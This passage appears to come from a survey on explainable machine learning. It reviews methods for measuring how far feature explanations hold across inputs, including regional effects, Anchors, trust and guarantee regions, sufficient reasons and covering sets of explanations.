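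RHALE estimates heterogeneity by dividing a feature's range into bins and computing the standard deviation of the slopes in each. If a bin is too wide, the standard deviation also includes changes in the slope along the feature's range. A single bin for the lender's debt would give a standard deviation of 0.5 where the true heterogeneity is 0. If a bin is too narrow, it contains too few inputs for a reliable estimate. Gkolemis and colleagues choose bins of varying width by minimising the total variance inside them, after slightly reducing the variance counted for bins that contain many inputs.

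In the main example from Gkolemis and colleagues, X₂ has a slope of −5 when X₃ is negative and 5 when it is positive. The average slope is 0, and RHALE correctly gives a standard deviation of 5. For X₃ it gives an average of 0 and no heterogeneity, and they conclude that X₃ is unrelated to the output. That is wrong in the ordinary sense of "unrelated", because when X₂ = 0.5, the output jumps from −2.5 to 2.5 as X₃ crosses zero. Slopes don't capture such jumps, and the predictions of models built from decision trees change only in jumps. Measuring effects in those models therefore requires comparing predictions at different values of the feature.

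### Splitting the inputs into regions

If a feature's effect varies because of an interaction, the inputs can often be divided into groups within which the effect hardly varies. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) presents GADGET, a method that finds such groups with a decision tree. At each step, GADGET looks for the split that most reduces heterogeneity within the two resulting regions, summed over the features of interest. For x₁ × x₂, splitting on the sign of x₂ reduces the heterogeneity of x₁ from 1 to 0 and gives two explanations, a slope of 1 where x₂ is positive and −1 where it is negative.

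Real interactions are seldom this simple. If x₂ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the variance of the slope is 1/3 before the split and 1/12 after it. Splitting each region again reduces the variance to 1/48 but leaves four explanations, so someone has to decide when to stop splitting.

Instead of slopes, GADGET can also use partial dependence, which varies one feature while keeping the others at their actual values, or plots of SHAP values. In bike rental data, the average curve for time of day hides two quite different patterns, one for working days and one for days off. Herbinger and colleagues' earlier method, REPID, finds separate regions for each feature, while GADGET finds one set of regions for several features together.

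*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses such regions to build a model. The model, a CALM, gives each feature one curve per region and adds up the curves that apply. It takes its measure of heterogeneity from GADGET and its separate tree for each feature from REPID. On the bike data, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off, while humidity needs only one curve.

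CALM's results give some evidence of how many explanations a model needs. Across 24 datasets, CALM used about eight more curves than a model with a single curve per feature. It was more accurate than that model on 11 datasets and tied on the other 13. Compared with a model that adds a two-dimensional surface for each important pair of features, CALM was more accurate on one dataset, tied on 12 and less accurate on 11. So a few conditional explanations capture some of the accuracy that interactions add, but often not all of it.

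The regions were also fairly stable. When the researchers refitted CALM on five overlapping portions of the data, 71 per cent of the features kept exactly the same splitting features every time.

The same paper includes a user test in which 25 people answered questions about how the hour affects predicted rentals. They got 54 per cent right with CALM's curves and 34 per cent with the rival model's surfaces. The study was small, didn't vary the order of the two kinds of plot, and didn't include a single average curve for comparison. Still, it suggests that a few explanations with clear conditions attached are easier to use than one complicated explanation.

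In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) group inputs by feature importance instead. Their method, R-LOCO, measures a feature's importance for each input by refitting the model without that feature and checking how much worse the prediction becomes. It then clusters inputs with similar importances and gives each input its cluster's average importances.

They tested it on a model that adds X₁ and X₂ when X₆ is negative and X₃ and X₄ otherwise. R-LOCO's two top-ranked features were the right ones 97 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for LIME, 41 per cent for SHAP and 50 per cent for a single ranking of the whole dataset. SHAP does badly because its attributions also reflect the branch not in use, as they did with the patient groups earlier, and this test counts that as an error. When Amoukou and Brunel added interactions within each branch, R-LOCO's score fell to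 67 per cent.

For x₁ × x₂, R-LOCO gives all four inputs importances of (1, 1), because removing either feature makes the best prediction 0 and the squared error 1 for every input. The inputs therefore end up in one cluster, and the explainer would be fully global by any measure of spread. That is accurate for how important each feature is, but it doesn't reflect that the direction of each feature's effect reverses with the sign of the other.

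Amoukou and Brunel discuss a similar case, X₂ × sign(X₁), and propose adding the signed error to the importances so that clustering can separate inputs with positive and negative X₁. This doesn't work because the signed error is the model's output, which can be the same for both signs of X₁. For example, the inputs (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) both have an output of −0.5, so they get identical entries.

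### Comparing two explanation distributions

Some researchers measure the distance between two observed explanation distributions instead of the spread of one. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) uses this distance to monitor models after release, when there are no known outcomes to check their predictions against. It compares the SHAP explanations of new inputs with those of inputs like the training data. A large distance means the model uses its features differently on the new inputs.

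Their simplest example is the model f = x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution as before, so monitoring them doesn't reveal the shift. But SHAP's attributions rise by 1 on average for x₁ and fall by 1 on average for x₂.

The tools are the same as for globalness, but the results can be completely different. In this example, the new cloud of explanations is a copy of the old one shifted by (1, −1), so the Wasserstein distance between them is √2. With a fixed radius, Wasserstein Globalness is the same for both clouds, because centring removes the shift. Mean pairwise distance and a Vendi Score with Gaussian similarity don't change either.

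The reverse can happen too. In practice, Mougan and colleagues train a classifier to tell old explanations from new ones, instead of computing a distance, and flag a change if it does better than chance. For simplicity, they use a linear classifier. Suppose half of a feature's attributions were −0.5 and half were 0.5, and they are now −1 and 1. The explanations vary more around the same average, but a linear classifier can do no better than chance at ranking new explanations above old ones. Such a monitor would miss a change in globalness alone, so anyone who cares about both should also track a measure of spread.

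The two distributions can also come from two groups of people. In the doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) proposes that a model treats social groups equally if its explanations have the same distribution in each group. The lender's two branches would fail this test because the Wasserstein distance between their gradients is 1, although each branch is fully global on its own. The bracket in the convexity formula at the start of this section also measures the difference between two groups. It is zero only when their explanations have the same distribution, so any difference between the groups adds to the overall spread when they are pooled.

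## How far a single explanation holds

Measures of spread compare explanations with one another. Checking whether an explanation made for one input is also correct for others requires a different calculation.

For the model f(x) = |x|, with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the gradient at x = 0.5 is 1, so the explanation there is the line g(x) = x. This line gives the right output for every input from 0 to 1, which is half of them. The gradient at any negative input gives the line g(x) = −x, which is right for the other half, so two explanations cover the whole model.

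A spread score depends only on the two slopes, 1 and −1, and their equal weights, not on where each slope applies. A zigzag model with a hundred short straight pieces whose slopes alternate between 1 and −1 would have the same score, even though the line fitted at any one input would be exact for only 1 per cent of inputs.

An explanation's coverage is the share of inputs to which it applies. For example, the line g(x) = x has 50 per cent coverage as an explanation of the model |x|, because it matches the model only on the non-negative half of the inputs.

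### Rules that state their own scope

In work on explaining individual predictions, the idea of maximising coverage goes back to *Anchors*, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who had also devised LIME. They noticed that someone reading a LIME explanation can't tell where it stops applying. In one review, the word "not" made a model's prediction more positive because it came before "bad", and a reader could easily expect "not" to have the same effect in a review that says "not good".

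An anchor is an if-then rule, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive". Its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the explained input. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule.

Improving one score often worsens the other. Suppose a classifier labels an input "high" when |x| is above 0.4, and someone wants to explain the label for x = 0.5:

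| Rule for "high" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| x > 0.4 | 100% | 30% |
| x > 0.2 | 75% | 40% |
| No condition | 60% | 100% |

Ribeiro and colleagues settle the trade-off by fixing a minimum precision, usually 95 per cent, and looking for the rule that reaches it with the most coverage. Their search starts from a rule with no conditions and adds one condition at a time. At each step it keeps the ten most precise candidates, and it uses most of its model queries on candidates whose precision is hard to tell apart.

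On three tabular datasets, the anchor rules had an average precision of at least 93 per cent, but their average coverage ranged from 1 to 29 per cent. For one model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, a single anchor covered 4.8 per cent of cases on average, and ten anchors chosen to cover as many cases as possible together covered about 50 per cent. Inputs near a decision boundary are the hardest to cover. For one person whom an income model placed just above its threshold, the rule needed nine conditions, so it would fit very few other people.

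Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the rules on 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students predicted a model's output for new inputs and could answer "I don't know". After they saw one anchor, 93 to 100 per cent of their predictions were correct, depending on the task, compared with 58 to 98 per cent after one LIME explanation. They also made fewer predictions with anchors, which suggests that they recognised when a rule didn't apply. On the income data, the advantage disappeared after a second explanation (87 per cent for anchors and 90 for LIME). The study compared rules with lists of weights, so some of the benefit may come from the format rather than the stated scope.

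### Trust regions

An attribution comes without conditions, but one can search for the region in which it works. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest box centred on the explained input x₀. They treat the explanation as a formula e that anyone can apply to other inputs, and score it against the model f:

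fidelity(x) = 1 − |f(x) − e(x)|

The task is to find the largest half-width w such that fidelity stays at or above a threshold θ for every input whose features each lie within w of their values in x₀.

For |x| at x₀ = 0.5, a threshold of θ = 1 gives the box from 0 to 1. Most of the published experiments use θ = 0.75, which allows errors of up to 0.25. The line g(x) = x is then acceptable down to x = −0.125, and its coverage rises from 50 to 56 per cent.

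A loose threshold can give an uninformative explanation high coverage. The constant formula e(x) = 0.5 meets the threshold for half the inputs at θ = 0.75 and for all of them at θ = 0.5. Coverage therefore means little unless it is reported with the threshold.

Centring the box on x₀ can also understate how far an explanation holds. At x₀ = 0.1 the explanation is the same line as at 0.5, but with a threshold of 1 the box can only run from 0 to 0.2. It therefore covers 10 per cent of the inputs, although the line is right for 50 per cent.

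Nobody can check every point in a box, so the search relies on samples. It queries the model at points inside a trial box and looks for a failure. If all the points pass, the next box is up to twice as wide. If one fails, the next width is halfway between the failed width and the last one that passed. Dhurandhar and colleagues offer three ways to pick the points:

- **Uniform:** spread them evenly over the part of the box that earlier steps haven't covered.
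- **Incremental:** scatter some centres and sample around each, using more centres in each round.
- **Adaptive:** do the same, but repeatedly drop the half of the centres with the least sign of trouble and sample more around the rest.

The uniform strategy did well with up to about 100 features, and the adaptive one was best with tens of thousands.

The guarantee concerns the worst fidelity in the box. Let s be the share of the sampled region where fidelity is within ε of that worst value. With Q uniform queries,

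P(the lowest fidelity found is within ε of the true lowest) ≥ 1 − e^(−Qs)

If s is 1 per cent, the probability that 1,000 queries all miss the bad area is at most 0.005 per cent. If s is 0.01 per cent, the probability is about 90 per cent. In practice s is unknown, and Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled fidelities. That estimate is least reliable when failures are rare, which is when the user most needs it.

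Failures become very rare as the number of features grows. In the main synthetic test, the model in effect adds up its d features, and the explanation gives each a slope of 0.75 instead of 1. The error is 0.25 × |x₁ + … + x_d|, which is largest in the two corners where the features are all at their maximum or all at their minimum. For θ = 0.75 the correct half-width is therefore 1/d, or 0.0001 with 10,000 features.

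With 100 features, if a box is twice as wide as it should be, the explanation fails in only about 2 parts in 10¹⁹ of the box's volume, so ten thousand uniform queries would almost never find a failure. Yet the published half-width for the uniform strategy in this case is 0.01, which is correct. Sampling alone can't explain that result, so the search's starting width may have kept the answer small.

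On real data, LIME's boxes were typically much wider than SHAP's. In one case from a home-loan credit dataset, LIME's fidelity was only 0.87 at the explained input, where SHAP's is typically 1, but LIME's stayed above the threshold farther from the input. In another case, LIME's fidelity was below the threshold at the input itself, so it had no box. The comparison also depends on how SHAP's contributions are turned into a formula, because they aren't slopes. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, −1), SHAP gives (2, −1). Using these numbers as slopes would predict 3, but the model's output is 1.

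The credit data also give some evidence that explanations are modestly more alike where one of them provably works. Dhurandhar and colleagues certified LIME explanations for 22 applicants and compared each with fresh explanations for other applicants. The two explanations shared an average of 85 per cent of their top five features when the other applicant was inside the box where the certified explanation provably works, and 77 per cent when the other applicant was outside it.

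They also found that reusing certified explanations could save about 80 per cent of the model queries that LIME would otherwise need. For this estimate, they counted an applicant as covered if the most important 60 per cent of her features fell inside the box. The certificate requires all 23 features to be inside it, but in a separate check, fidelity usually stayed above the threshold under the looser rule.

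### Guarantee regions

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, give each feature its own lower and upper limit, so the box needn't be centred on the input. On |x|, every positive input gets the full box from 0 to 1. They also allow a few failures. In their experiments, a simple surrogate model must match the complex one, within a chosen tolerance, over at least 99 per cent of the box's volume, and a statistical test must establish this with 99 per cent confidence. They look for the qualifying box with the largest volume.

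They prove that even approximating the largest box can take a number of model evaluations that grows like the binomial coefficient "D choose D/2", where D is the number of features. That is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. Their algorithm therefore settles for a large box:

1. Find an interval for each feature by varying it alone.
2. Combine features into groups, using the intervals already found as outer limits, and add one feature at a time.
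3. At each stage, sample points, mark where the surrogate matches the model, and look for the largest box that contains no failures.
4. Draw fresh points from that box. If any fails, add it to the known failures and search again.

A box passes only if every fresh point matches. A single test at 99 per cent purity and 99 per cent confidence needs 459 points. The algorithm runs many tests, so it makes each one stricter.

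To see how much data the boxes cover, Havasi and colleagues generated clusters of points, trained a random forest on them and explained its predictions with linear surrogates. The table gives the average share of the explained point's cluster that fell inside that point's region.

| Method | 2 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere around the point | 8% | 0.5% |
| Box grown greedily from the point | 67% | 14% |
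| Guarantee region | 82% | 53% |

A small region can also show that an explanation is misleading. The lender's applicant B has below-average debt, and her gradient, (2, 0), makes debt look irrelevant. A guarantee region for that gradient would stop at about average debt, where the penalty begins, which would show that debt is irrelevant only below that level.

Havasi and colleagues tested this on five datasets with surrogates that gave an important feature zero weight. The box was long in that feature's direction when the model ignored the feature, and much shorter when the model used it. They tested only points where the surrogate was known to fail over a substantial part of the feature's range, which made the two cases easier to separate. One accurate explanation also got a short box, because the search doesn't always find the largest one. A long box is therefore stronger evidence than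 a short one, which is a reason to investigate.

### What a box leaves out

The region where an explanation holds may not be a box. For f = |x₁ − x₂| on a square, the explanation "x₁ minus x₂" is correct wherever x₁ is larger, a triangle that covers half the square. The largest box that fits inside this triangle covers only a quarter of the square, so it misses half of the region where the explanation holds.

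The loss grows with the number of features. A box that spans 90 per cent of every feature's range contains 35 per cent of the total volume with 10 features and 4 per cent with 30. Volume can also be a poor measure of coverage. Real data don't fill the space evenly, so a large box may contain hardly any actual inputs.

Averaging fidelity over a neighbourhood avoids the need for a box, but the average can hide a poor fit near the explained input. In an experiment with LIME on census income data, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found that the surrogate matched the model markedly worse near that input than across the neighbourhood as a whole. Most of the sampled points lay further out, where agreement was better, and they raised the average.

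### Sufficient reasons

Formal methods are designed to give certainty instead of high probability. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The earlier lender approves anyone with a high income or large savings, so for an applicant with a high income, income alone is a sufficient reason for approval.

An explanation that lists exact numerical values may apply only to people with those same values. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) therefore replaces each value with the widest set of values that still guarantees the prediction. For example, an explanation for a patient aged 56 might also hold for patients aged 50 to 60.

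Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, find each limit of a feature's range in a single optimisation step instead of widening the range bit by bit. Widening one feature's range fully can leave little room to widen the next, so their second method holds back some features at first. It covered up to 73 per cent more instances but took 56 per cent more computing time. They tested only linear classifiers and neural networks, on 12 datasets.

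*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) defines a global sufficient reason as a set of features whose values determine the prediction for every input. For the lender with the either-or rule, that set is income and savings, because the lender still has to check savings when an applicant's income is low. Since the set must be sufficient for every input, even the smallest one contains every feature that ever affects a prediction, which may be all of them.

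*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies a softer version in which the prediction only has to stay the same with some minimum probability. The local value is the probability that one applicant's decision stays the same when the other features take random values. The global value is the average of that probability over all applicants. In the table, the four combinations of income and savings are equally common.

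| Features held fixed | Applicant with low income and large savings | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Income | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Savings | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For the single applicant, fixing income lowers the value from 0.75 to 0.5, because people with low incomes are less likely to be approved. The average rises with every added feature, and Bassan and colleagues prove that it never falls.

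This difference determines how hard the search is. A simple algorithm starts with all the features and removes them one at a time while the value stays high enough. If removing a feature can never raise the value, the algorithm can safely stop once removing any one feature would make the value too low. For a single input, removing a feature can raise the value, so removing two features together may be acceptable even when removing either alone isn't. The algorithm may therefore stop too soon.

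| Task | For one input | For the average over inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a set with no unnecessary features, for a decision tree with independent features | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| The same for a neural network or tree ensemble, over a fixed dataset | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Come close to the smallest possible set, over a fixed dataset | No bounded approximation | Within a constant factor, if features are independent |

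A polynomial-time method is one whose work grows manageably with the size of the problem. No such method exists for an NP-hard task unless P = NP, and the same condition applies to the "no bounded approximation" entry.

The positive result for neural networks is limited in practice because it relies on averaging over a dataset and comparing each applicant only with others who share the fixed values. If every applicant has a slightly different income, each one matches only herself, so the prediction never changes and income alone counts as a perfect reason, whatever the model does. Avoiding this requires grouping incomes into ranges first.

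*Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2026) uses the same name for something closer to an anchor. Its global sufficient reason is a condition that guarantees a given class for every input that meets it, and the best one covers the largest number of possible inputs. Unlike the sides of a box, these conditions can compare features. In one example, a bank approves anyone who has stable employment and either both debt and a credit history or neither. With four yes-or-no features, that condition covers 4 of the 16 possible applicants.

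For a perceptron, which adds up weighted features and applies a threshold, one can efficiently check both that a condition is always right and that no other covers more inputs. For a neural network with several layers, the first check alone is co-NP-complete, so an efficient method is very unlikely to exist. This doesn't contradict the polynomial-time result of Bassan and colleagues, because they average over the inputs in a dataset, whereas Calautti and colleagues require a guarantee for every possible input.

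How useful the probabilistic version is in practice remains unclear. Yang (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation*, describes earlier work on it as purely theoretical and proposes experiments, but reports no results yet.

### From one explanation to a whole explainer

Each region belongs to one explanation, so scoring an explainer requires combining regions. The easiest way is to average their coverage over many inputs. For the gradient on |x|, the average is 50 per cent if the boxes can be off-centre and 37.5 per cent if they must be centred. But an average doesn't show how much the regions overlap, and explanations that each cover half the inputs might all cover the same half.

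Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, take account of overlap by asking how few explanations are enough. They generate a large set of local explanations, often one per input, and then choose a small subset S. Its coverage is

C(S, ε) = share of inputs for which at least one explanation in S has an error of at most ε

With no tolerance for error, the subset {slope 1} covers half the inputs of |x|, and {slope 1, slope −1} covers them all. The zigzag model needs a hundred explanations for full coverage, so this count distinguishes it from |x|, even though the two have the same spread score. The count also avoids the problem of units, because it compares predicted outputs instead of attributions. However, it works only for explanations that can make predictions, which rules out SAGE.

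Finding the best subset of a given size is NP-hard in general, so the algorithm repeatedly adds whichever explanation increases coverage most. This always achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage for the same number of explanations, and in the experiments it came close to the best. Seppäläinen and colleagues found that as few as five explanations could replace hundreds on many problems.

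*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies a similar count to image models, with explanations made of recognisable concepts instead of pixels. With the best-performing way of removing concepts from images, at most five explanations were enough to cover every image for each of the four model behaviours tested. A few explanations applied to many images and a long tail applied to only a handful, a difference that average coverage would hide.

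A small covering set doesn't tell a reader which explanation fits a given input. An input counts as covered if any explanation in the set fits it, and finding out which one requires the model's output. For |x|, a reader who has the slopes 1 and −1 also needs to know that the first is for positive inputs. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) keeps this information by treating coverage as the set of inputs that an explanation accounts for. The paper uses these sets to discard explanations that become redundant when some features constrain others. A coverage percentage alone couldn't reveal this redundancy.
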